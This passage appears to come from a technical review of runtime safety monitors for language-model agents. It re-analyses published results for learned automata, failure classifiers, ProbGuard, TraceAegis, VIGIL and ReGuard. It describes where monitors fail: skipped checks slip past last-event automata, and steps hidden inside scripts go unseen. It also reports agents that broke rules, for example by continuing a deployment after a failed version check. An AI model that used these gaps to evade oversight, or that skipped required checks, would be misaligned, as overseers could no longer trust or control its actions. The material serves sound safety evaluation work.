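| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
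| ATBench | safety benchmark | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop use | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop use | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | coding, synthetic | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

Of the other three collections, one contains only failures and one has no outcome labels. In the third, the last event of each run is "complete" or "incomplete", so a classifier gets a perfect score by reading that event.

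### The automaton as a bigram model

Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict each run's next event from transition counts. A state records only the last event, so the prediction can depend only on that event. On all twelve collections, the automaton's predictions were within 0.0009 bits of those from a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it.

Cross-entropy, measured here in bits, is the average of −log₂ *p* over all events, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the event that occurred. A score of 1 bit is equivalent to narrowing the next event to two equally likely options. Across five collections, the automata averaged 0.93 bits, compared with 2.44 for a model that used only each event's frequency. Models that also used earlier events reached about 0.73 bits.

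At least in these logs, the previous event accounts for most of what anyone could predict about the next one. An operator could get the same predictions from a table of event pairs, without building an automaton.

### Failing runs fit the automaton too

Replay fitness predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The training runs included both failures and successes, and both kinds of test run almost always had a fitness of 1, so fitness could not distinguish them.

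A deviation monitor built from these automata would therefore rarely raise an alarm. OSWorld has the lowest average fitness, 0.997. If runs that deviate do so halfway through on average, about 0.6% of its runs would set off an alarm. The monitor would have very few false alarms, but it would miss nearly every failure.

Extracting the automaton from successful runs only would not help in the customer-service collections, because successes and failures produced automata with the same structure. It looks more promising for SWE-agent, where the successes used only 16 transitions and 9 of the 25 states, while the failures used 60 transitions and all 25 states. However, only 334 of the 2,000 runs succeeded, so some of the transitions missing from the successes may just be rare, and a monitor built from the successes would raise false alarms on those.

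### What the classifier adds

The AUROCs of up to 0.94 come from a classifier made of many small decision trees, which Cho and colleagues trained on labelled runs to predict failure. To get its features, they replayed each run and recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages in that state were and how often errors occurred. They added five measures of surprise, such as the run's cross-entropy and its least likely transition.

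The monitor needs examples of failure, which makes it closer to a risk monitor than to a deviation monitor. The automaton mainly sorts the measurements by state. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier with features for each state had an AUROC of 0.813, while one that used only the sequence of events, with no automaton, had 0.793. This small gain may not be due to the automaton, since the features for each state included message lengths and error rates, which the sequence of events does not contain.

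Some of the best features also become available too late. In a companion article, Cho and colleagues report that 94.8% of successful SWE-agent runs reach the state where the agent submits its work, compared with 55.7% of failed runs. Submission alone separates successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.70, but a monitor cannot be sure that a run will not submit until the run ends.

ATBench is the only collection with safety labels, and about half of its runs are unsafe. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.894 on it, but counts of each event alone gave only 0.553, so the unsafe runs consist of much the same events as the safe ones. Most of the classifier's performance evidently comes from its other features, and some of these, like message length, could reflect how the benchmark's unsafe runs were produced rather than anything dangerous in them. The result is encouraging, but it is for complete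 runs, and Cho and colleagues did not test how early the classifier could detect the unsafe ones.

### Hard tasks or bad runs?

A classifier can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it uses no information from the individual runs beyond which task they belong to. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

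Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Cho and colleagues' classifier from its published description and tested it on all 80,036 SWE-agent runs, of which the original study used 2,000. On complete runs its AUROC was 0.806, close to the original 0.799. But fewer than 0.03% of the pairs of runs used to calculate the 0.806 compare two attempts at the same task by the same model. When the team compared only such pairs, the AUROC after the agent's first turn was 0.507. A predictor that used only the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task had an AUROC of 0.945 over all runs.

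They also found a flaw in how Cho and colleagues measured early warning. The original study tested the classifier when a run was 25% or 50% complete, but nobody can tell how complete a run is until it ends. Testing at these points leaks the run's length to the classifier, which helps it predict failure because failing runs tend to be longer. The rebuilt classifier had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 when tested after a fixed number of turns, chosen to cover about as much of each run.

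The customer-service results probably also depend on task difficulty. Four models attempted the same tasks, and Cho and colleagues split the runs at random, so most test tasks are likely to appear in the training data. On tau2-bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the same agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the task. This score's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.90 for retail and telecom agents, not far from the classifier's 0.78 and 0.94.

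A run can still contain signs that it will fail. With another set of features, the team's AUROC within the same task rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. Unfortunately, the signs are clearest in weak agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports the same result for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study covered 3,492 runs on 500 programming issues, and its predictors used the text of each run instead of an automaton's states. After 20 steps, their AUROC was about 0.63. A score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. Adding the text predictors to a combination of this score and the model's identity made no measurable difference.

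Shi and Assunção point out that the right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the issue is too hard, the operator should stop the run or ask a person for help. If the model is too weak, a stronger one might succeed. Retrying with the same model helps only if the failure was specific to that run, which the operator could not determine from the predictors' output.

A score that reflects the task can still help an operator decide which runs to review for safety, but it is a poor reason to interrupt one run and not another. Neither team repeated the check on ATBench, so it is unclear how much of the 0.894 would remain if only runs of the same task were compared.

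### A monitor that flags almost everything

Cho and colleagues also simulated a runtime monitor on four collections. Its main rule raises an alarm when the cycle rate, which increases as the agent revisits states, exceeds a threshold. A second rule requires a minimum number of distinct states. On SWE-agent, with a threshold of 0.778, the monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, and it raised its alarms on average 32% of the way through a run.

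The monitor's 95.5% recall and 85.9% precision are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of the 400 test runs failed. About 337 runs failed and 63 succeeded. The monitor flagged about 322 of the failures and raised about 375 alarms in total. It therefore also flagged about 53 of the 63 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 84%.

Flagging every run would give an F1 score of 0.914, higher than this monitor's 0.904. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to judge the monitor by AUROC. Its AUROC was 0.66 at the 25% checkpoint, but information about the run's length leaks into that result.

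They report that stopping flagged runs would have saved 68% of the remaining computation on average. It would also have stopped 53 of the 63 successful runs, reducing the agent's success rate from about 16% to 2.5%.

Results on the other collections were mixed. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and lift, where lift is precision divided by the share of runs that fail.

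| Collection | Runs that fail | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 84% | 95.5% | 85.9% | 84% |
| tau2-bench airline | 60% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 37% |
| tau2-bench retail | 33% | 60.0% | 31.0% | 65% |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 100% | 16.0% | 100% |

Only the airline result is clearly better than chance. On SWE-smith the monitor flagged every run, and on tau2-bench retail it flagged successes slightly more often than failures.

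The relationship between looping and failure also varies by setting. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 against 25.3), but on WebArena the successful runs looped more, perhaps because finding something on a website takes some exploration. A rule that flags high cycle rates would therefore flag successful WebArena runs more often than failed ones.

The rule may also partly measure run length. The published averages are consistent with a cycle rate defined as the share of steps that return to a state already visited. Under that definition, an agent that moves among seven states will have a cycle rate above 0.778 at its 32nd step, however well it is doing.

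A higher threshold makes the monitor more selective. These figures are for SWE-agent with the cycle-rate rule alone, and the false-alarm rates again follow from the published numbers:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average point of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 72% | 39% of the run |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% | 63% |
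| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% | 59% |

At the highest threshold, the monitor detected about 38 of the 337 failures and raised no false alarms. Cho and colleagues suggest this setting for automatic interventions, where a mistake has serious consequences. But the test included only 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%.

With the same error rates, but an agent that failed only 20% of the time, half of the alarms at a threshold of 0.917 would be false. The original monitor's precision would fall to 22%, barely better than the 20% expected from picking runs at random.

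### Skipped steps are the easiest to miss

Cho and colleagues altered the test runs to measure how strict the automata are. The automata rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of those with shuffled events. Such traces are easy to reject. SWE-agent's automaton allows only 51 of 600 possible combinations of state and next event, so a random trace of even ten events has almost no chance of being accepted.

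Changing a single event is a harder test. An automaton of this kind checks only pairs of neighbouring events, so the results depend on how many new pairs the change creates. The table gives the usual number of new pairs for a change in the middle of a run and the range of rejection rates across seven collections.

| Change to the run | New pairs | Runs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring events | 3 | 93–100% |
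| Insert an event | 2 | 90–100% |
| Replace an event | 2 | 77–100% |
| Delete an event | 1 | 61–98% |

Deleting an event from a run creates only one new pair of adjacent events, and the automaton accepts the shortened run if that pair appears anywhere in the logs. The coding agent's last-event automaton therefore accepted the untested deployment (edit, review, deploy). The telecom automaton had the lowest rejection rate, at 61% of the shortened runs, but the automata for the other two customer-service collections also rejected only 77% and 80%.

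Many safety rules require a check before an action, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing the account. An agent breaks such a rule by skipping the check, and omissions are the changes these automata detect least reliably. If a particular check matters, it makes more sense to write a small automaton for that rule by hand than to rely on the learned one to detect a missing check.

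The automata are much better at detecting gross changes. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one collection on another collection's automaton, fitness was never above 0.51, so low fitness would show immediately that a monitor was connected to the wrong agent. Replacing 10% of the events with random ones from the same alphabet was also easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.917.

### One automaton for four models

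The tau2-bench runs come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Cho and colleagues extracted one automaton from all four models' runs, its fitness was 1.000 on each model's runs. They conclude that the tools, prompts and tasks do more than the model to determine which events can follow each other.

An operator could conveniently keep the same monitor after changing models, but replay fitness would not reveal the change. If a provider replaced one of the four models with another, the new model might fail in different ways while its runs still fitted the automaton perfectly.

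The failure classifier's performance depends on the model. Its average AUROC was 0.877 on the model that supplied its training runs and 0.786 on the others, and for the worst pair of models it was 0.54. An operator could therefore have a classifier that no longer works and be unable to tell from the fitness score.

### The comparison with ProbGuard

Cho and colleagues also compared their classifier with ProbGuard, the risk monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built on predicates chosen by experts. Nobody had written such predicates for these collections, so they used the last event as the state. For the unsafe states, they chose the events that were most typical of failing runs. They tried 20 settings and reported the best result for each collection:

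| Collection | ProbGuard | Classifier on the automaton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |

The classifier scored higher than ProbGuard on all five, with an average AUROC of 0.817 against 0.641. Choosing the best of 20 settings favoured ProbGuard, but removing its predicates hurt it much more, because they contain its information about what is dangerous. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that ProbGuard's strength comes from these predicates.

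They partly attribute ProbGuard's lower scores to states with too few visits. This is unconvincing because both methods had essentially one state per event. A likelier reason is that the classifier learned from dozens of features, including message lengths and errors, while ProbGuard had only one estimated probability per step. The comparison shows that ProbGuard predicts task failure poorly when nobody has defined what is unsafe, but not which method is better at preventing a specific danger.

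### Detectors that also check content

Some violations leave the order of events unchanged, so no automaton over tool names can detect them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a learned model of the order with a check of the content. It uses normal traces to assign each tool to a level, and tools on the same level can occur in any order. It then splits each run into short units, such as the steps that lead to an orthopaedics referral. A language model summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example after a patient reports knee or arm pain. The monitor raises an alarm if a run contains an unfamiliar unit or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions.

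The team tested this on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and on one that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they created 150 abnormal runs that used tools in an unfamiliar order and 150 that used a familiar order but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, recall was 96% and precision 97% for the hospital agent, and both were 93% for the purchasing agent.

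For the purchasing agent, the monitor checked content less reliably than order. It detected all 150 runs with steps in an unfamiliar order but missed 20 of the 150 runs with the wrong content. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, it missed 86 of those 150 runs. The learned order also helped prevent false alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed it, precision for the clinic agent fell from 97% to 65%.

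Half of the test runs were abnormal, which raises the measured precision. The published figures imply false-alarm rates of about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, as Zhang found in real coding sessions, precision would fall to about 37% and 21%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the monitor at a technology company, where a team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The monitor detected 132 of 140 runs in which the attackers had tampered with the agent's sequence of steps. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings instead of after. An attack that removed the verification might have been harder to detect, because this agent verifies its findings only when it considers that necessary. Liu and colleagues did not report how many false alarms the monitor raised at the company.

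*SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor for multi-agent systems that builds its initial graph from the system's specifications, such as agents' roles and tool descriptions, rather than from traces. Missing traces therefore can't cause false alarms at the outset, but the initial graph will lack anything the specifications omit. The monitor compares events with a library of attack paths, which grows as new attacks are discovered.

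### What would happen after an alarm

A replay can show fairly well what happens if the monitor stops a run, because the rest of the recording then no longer matters. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this for 250 coding tasks with ten recorded attempts each. The aim was to solve as many tasks as possible within a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that language models process). The monitor used the rebuilt classifier to stop unpromising runs after five turns.

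Stopping runs solved no more tasks than working through the list in order, and 17 to 49 fewer than choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and cost. Adding the monitor to this second strategy made no clear difference. The team simulated more accurate monitors and estimated that stopping runs would help only with an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 among runs of the same task. The early monitors they tested had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55.

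These thresholds apply to saving computation. A safety monitor could be worth having at a lower accuracy if a violation is far worse than a lost run, but the simulation does not include violations.

If the monitor warns the agent instead of stopping it, a replay cannot show how the agent would have responded, because the recording contains only what it did without the warning. The agent might have corrected its mistake, ignored the message, or abandoned a plan that would have worked. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines agents that a second language model interrupts when it predicts failure. It estimates that even perfect predictions would raise the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent in the middle of a run can also do harm.

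## Trials in which the monitor intervenes

Researchers have to let the monitor act during a live run to find out how an agent responds to an alarm. Wang and Wei did this with ProbGuard, using the expert predicates that were missing from the replay comparison. The figures below come from the latest version, from 2026, unless otherwise noted, because the earlier version, Pro²Guard, uses different examples and defines the threshold differently.

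### When ProbGuard acts

At every step, ProbGuard uses the current state of its Markov chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In the earlier version, the threshold was an upper limit on the risk.

The earlier version's main example is a rule against having a fork in a microwave that is switched on. The rule needs only two predicates, whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on. While the fork is outside and the microwave is off, the estimated risk of an eventual violation is 0.04. Once the fork is inside, the risk rises to 0.34, although the microwave is still off and the agent has not broken the rule.

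The model checker gets such estimates from a system of equations in which each state's risk is the weighted average of the risks of its possible next states. Here is an invented chain that gives the same two numbers. With the fork outside, the agent puts it in with probability 12% and otherwise finishes safely. With the fork inside, it turns the microwave on with probability 31% and otherwise takes the fork out again. If *x* is the risk with the fork outside and *y* the risk with it inside, then

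*x* = 0.12*y* and *y* = 0.31 + 0.69*x*,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.04 and *y* ≈ 0.34.

With a threshold of θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the agent puts the fork in the microwave, because the probability of staying safe is then only 0.66. With θ = 0.5, it intervenes only once the microwave is on, which is too late.

Even if the estimate of 0.34 is exactly right, about two thirds of the runs that reach this point would have ended safely without help. A monitor that halts them all stops about two safe runs for every violation it prevents. In the stove example from the latest version, where the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.86, it would stop about six. Early warnings are bound to include many false alarms, so whether they are worthwhile depends heavily on how much disruption an alarm causes.

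ProbGuard lets the operator choose whether the monitor halts the agent, asks a person to decide, or prompts the agent to reconsider. In the version for LangChain, a framework for building agents, the monitor adds an alert to the agent's prompt with the rule at stake, the current state, and the risky transition with its probability. The agent still chooses its next action.

### Household tasks

Wang and Wei tested these responses with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini in SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated household tasks. The table shows unsafe behaviour as a percentage of its level without a monitor.

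| Response to an alarm | Unsafe behaviour | Runs completed | Completion relative to no monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 100% | 59.38% | 100% |
| Prompt to reconsider | 34.63% | 47.74% | 80.4% |
| Halt, strictest setting | 6.40% | 10.42% | 17.5% |

Halting therefore cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, and re-prompting cut it by 65.37%. The earlier version gives a completion rate of 17.54% for halting, which seems to be the relative figure in the last column rather than a different result.

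Cancelling 82.5% of tasks at random before they started would match the halting monitor's completion rate and cut unsafe behaviour by 82.5%. The monitor cut it by 93.6%, only 11 percentage points more. Re-prompting has a larger advantage over random cancellation. Cancelling 19.6% of tasks at random would match its completion rate, but re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 46 percentage points more than that would.

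Re-prompting is a much better use of the alarms unless a violation would be extremely harmful. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the Markov chain, because a safety reminder might make an agent more careful whenever it arrives. The natural control is to send the same reminder at every step or at random. The result also depends on how well the agent follows the alert. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer agent might follow alerts more reliably or need fewer of them.

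### Driving: warnings without interventions

Wang and Wei tested only ProbGuard's predictions in the Apollo driving simulator. They recorded when the monitor would have raised an alarm and how long afterwards the violation occurred, but it did not steer or brake. Apollo combines neural networks with handwritten control code and contains no language model.

Traffic laws often include deadlines, which the learned chain can't represent by itself. ProbGuard therefore runs a small handwritten automaton beside it. When a light turns yellow near a stop line, for example, the automaton starts counting down from 100 control cycles of 0.1 seconds each. It returns to its idle state if the car stops in time and moves to a violation state otherwise. The monitor estimates the probability that the chain and the automaton together never reach that violation state.

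The table gives the average warning time in seconds for seven scenarios that end in a violation. The last column is for REDriver at its strictest setting. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
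| Avoid a collision (first scenario) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Stop at a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop at a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Avoid a collision (second scenario) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation. Its false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the strictest setting, θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

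At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard's longest warning time was 15.84 seconds, but its average was under one second in three of the seven scenarios. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour needs about two seconds to stop. At this setting, ProbGuard warned later than REDriver in three scenarios, earlier in two and at the same time in two.

Where the warning time does not change with θ, the estimated safety must have fallen from above 0.7 to below 0.3 almost at once, so the chain works more like a switch than a gradual measure of risk. The monitor's running time is another constraint. In the driving tests it took about 100 milliseconds per decision, which is a full control cycle. For household agents it took less than 50 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

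### The PAC guarantee

The earlier version's PAC guarantee relied on a sampling formula that could fail when the risk depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. The latest version corrects this by multiplying the required number of visits to each state by (1.1*B*)². The conditioning number *B* bounds how much an error in the transition probabilities can grow in the final estimate.

In the earlier example, an agent at each step finishes safely with probability 1%, commits a violation with probability 1% and otherwise carries on, so its eventual risk of a violation is 50%. If the violation probability is really 1.1%, the eventual risk is 52.4%. The error grows from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points because the agent faces the same small risk many times.

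A car that reports its state ten times a second usually stays in the same abstract state from one report to the next, so *B* is between 10⁷ and 10⁸ in the driving tests. At *B* = 10⁷, the 1,087 visits required in the earlier ten-state example would grow to about 10¹⁷. Collecting that many observations of a single state at ten per second would take around 400 million years.

For driving, Wang and Wei therefore use a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. It requires between 185 and about 100,000 traces, depending on the accuracy wanted, but they used 30 per scenario. They acknowledge that this does not certify the models. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 runs suffice to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 30 runs the margin is 25 points, so a true safety probability of 0.5 could appear as 0.3 or 0.7.

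More traces would help only if each exit from a state is an independent draw with fixed probabilities, as the proof assumes. If the predicates leave out something relevant, such as how long the stove has been on, exits within one run are correlated, and 30 visits from a single run provide less information than 30 visits from different runs. By default, the sampling draws inputs uniformly, so the guarantee applies to that mixture of tasks and not to a household that mostly asks for cooking.

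Experts also have to fix the abstraction in advance. If they keep adding predicates until the warnings look right on the recorded traces, they are fitting the model to those traces, and the stated confidence is too high.

### How interventions make the model outdated

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from traces of an agent running without a monitor and does not update it afterwards, so the chain no longer describes the agent's behaviour once the monitor starts to intervene.

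Suppose an agent leaves the stove unattended in 14% of runs that reach a certain state, and an alert reduces this to 7%. The operator allows a risk of 10%. A chain learned before deployment still estimates the risk at 14%, so the monitor keeps sending alerts. The alerts keep the risk below the operator's limit, but the estimate is now twice the actual risk.

Retraining on the new runs makes the problem worse. The updated chain gives a risk of 7%, which is within the limit, so the alerts stop and the risk goes back up to 14%. After the next round of retraining, the alerts return. One remedy is to add a predicate that records whether the agent has already received an alert. This separates behaviour before an alert from behaviour after it, but it can double the number of states, and learning the new ones requires runs in which the monitor intervened.

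When the monitor halts a run, the operator can't tell whether it prevented a violation or raised a false alarm. If the operator logs halted runs as safe, retraining will push the estimated risk of the most dangerous states towards zero. Letting the agent continue past some alarms in a simulator would show what happens next without exposing anyone to harm.

These problems become severe if the model learns continuously. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that updates a Markov decision process after each recorded transition and periodically passes it to a model checker. The developer defines the states and actions by hand, a step that TriCEGAR was later designed to automate.

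The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs with 14 tools. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. After forming a hypothesis, for example, the agent searches the code base with probability 75% and looks for similar function calls with probability 25%. The checker uses the learned model to calculate the highest achievable probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of cycles. Crossing a threshold on either value can trigger an alert or end the run. The examples concern wasted effort more than safety, and Koohestani reports no false-alarm or detection rates.

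Continuous learning lets a model follow changes in the agent, but a model that weights all transitions equally adapts slowly. Suppose 50 of the first 1,000 visits to a state led to a violation, and the agent then changes so that half of new visits do. After another 100 visits, the estimate is still only 9%. Giving recent visits more weight would speed this up but make the estimates noisier.

AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which has an advantage when a monitor intervenes because it separates the agent's choice of tool from what happens next. An alert may change how often the coding agent runs its tests but leave the probability that a given test run passes roughly the same. The outcome probabilities can then remain valid after an intervention that invalidates a Markov chain.

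The drawback is that the model checker reports limits over all possible choices. If the coding agent can always deploy, the highest probability of an untested deployment is 1, however rarely the agent would deploy untested code. A monitor that uses this limit raises an alarm constantly.

### VIGIL: rules without a behaviour model

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes rules from the documents of an agent's skills instead of learning a model, which avoids the problem of the model becoming outdated. Skills, which many agents now use, are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from other companies. Their documents often contain rules, such as validating an archive before deleting the original files. VIGIL uses a language model to translate these rules into a formal language, and a logic solver then checks the agent's trace against them.

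The main example is a set of skills for finding moving objects in dashcam video. One skill estimates how the camera moved, and another uses that estimate, *M*, to separate moving objects from the background. The rules require the agent to validate *M* before using it. In a recorded run, the agent validated only the finished output. Every call was allowed and the output had the right format, so the only violation was that the agent hadn't validated *M* first.

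Under the formal rule, a step may use a value *x* only if an earlier step validated *x*. This resembles the deployment rule, except that the monitor needs a separate bit for every value. A finite automaton with a fixed alphabet can't store these bits if the number of values is unlimited. VIGIL can track every value because it keeps the whole trace. If the recorded facts contradict the rule, the solver identifies the call responsible, and the software can block it before it takes effect.

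Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 labelled runs. AgentSpec checks handwritten rules when the agent proposes an action, Progent permits only listed tool calls, and the third is a language model that reads the whole trace.

| Monitor | Violations detected (of 72) | Safe runs flagged (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
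| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

This is strong evidence that an explicit rule handles skipped steps well. Last-event automata were worst at detecting these changes. But the team kept a violation in the test set only if they could identify from the trace the broken rule and the events that broke it. The 96% recall therefore applies only to violations visible in the trace. VIGIL missed one run in which a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because both steps happened inside the script and never appeared in the trace.

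Some false alarms came from translation errors. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. If 2% of runs contained a violation and the false-alarm rate was 10%, only about 16% of alarms would be correct.

Violations were more common in a second study, which covered 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the team confirmed 34. In one confirmed case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line program was out of date. The version check failed, but the agent continued the deployment.

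VIGIL did not intervene in a live system either. The labelled runs were recordings, and in the second study the team replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. The results therefore show which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not how the agent would have responded.

VIGIL also treats its recorded facts as certain, but some rules depend on a detector that makes mistakes, such as one that looks for personal data in a message. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of leaks, and a leak gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of leaks get through, but if they fail on the same messages, 5% do, so a sound limit has to be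 5%. The paper reports a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard tests with tool-using agents.

A learned behaviour model would add little to VIGIL where a rule requires one step before another, because blocking the second step already prevents the violation. It could add more where a rule requires something to happen later. VIGIL checks these rules only when the run ends, whereas a risk monitor could warn that the agent is likely to forget the required step while the agent can still act. Logs can also reveal missing rules. NVIDIA's skill for running evaluations set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. A model of normal runs might have flagged the repetition, and someone could then have written the missing rule.

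### A risk predictor with a fallback policy

ProbGuard estimates what will happen if the agent carries on as usual. A monitor that can take over must determine whether it could still prevent the harm after the agent's next action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues use methods from control theory to build a guardrail, ReGuard, around this question.

They define a margin ℓ that measures the distance to failure, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that would occur in the future if the best possible fallback policy took over:

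*V* = max over policies of (min over future times of ℓ).

If *V* is negative, no policy can avoid failure. ReGuard estimates the corresponding value for each proposed action and lets the agent act while that value is positive. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The monitor doesn't need to intervene yet if the agent is very likely to crash in a minute but the fallback can still brake in time. It may need to intervene even when the risk is small if this is the last chance to recover.

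Pandya and colleagues trained the risk predictor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning, starting from a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. In a simple driving simulation with text descriptions of the road, ReGuard's fallback policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison policy with access to the true state reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The predictor wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible. But it flagged just 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover, so it overestimated the fallback's abilities.

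The team then used ReGuard to protect three other language models driving in simulation, and compared it with a monitor that only stops the run. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before the crash, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. The household tests showed the same trade-off, and stopping the run is not a real option for a car that is already moving. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

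Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stopping monitor did not help much, even though one such policy drove well on its own. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so it handed over control too late for recovery. An automaton-based monitor could fail in the same way if its designers set the alarm threshold without considering what the response can achieve.

In another test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by a language model, which makes the test similar to ProbGuard's alerts. Advice raised the share of successful runs from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard was given the correct steering direction in this test, so the remaining failures include cases where the warning was right and the driver ignored it.

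ReGuard's main limitation is that training requires a simulator that shows the consequences of actions. This was easy to provide in a shopping test, where failure meant exceeding a $50 budget, but few real tasks have such a clear measure of failure. Each new safety requirement also currently means training a new guardrail. In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the model it started from and seven for GPT-4o.

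A Markov decision process learned from logs could stand in for a missing simulator. But reinforcement learning looks for the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and some will look best only because the model is wrong about them. The fallback policy might then steer towards situations that seem safe because the logs contain no failures there.
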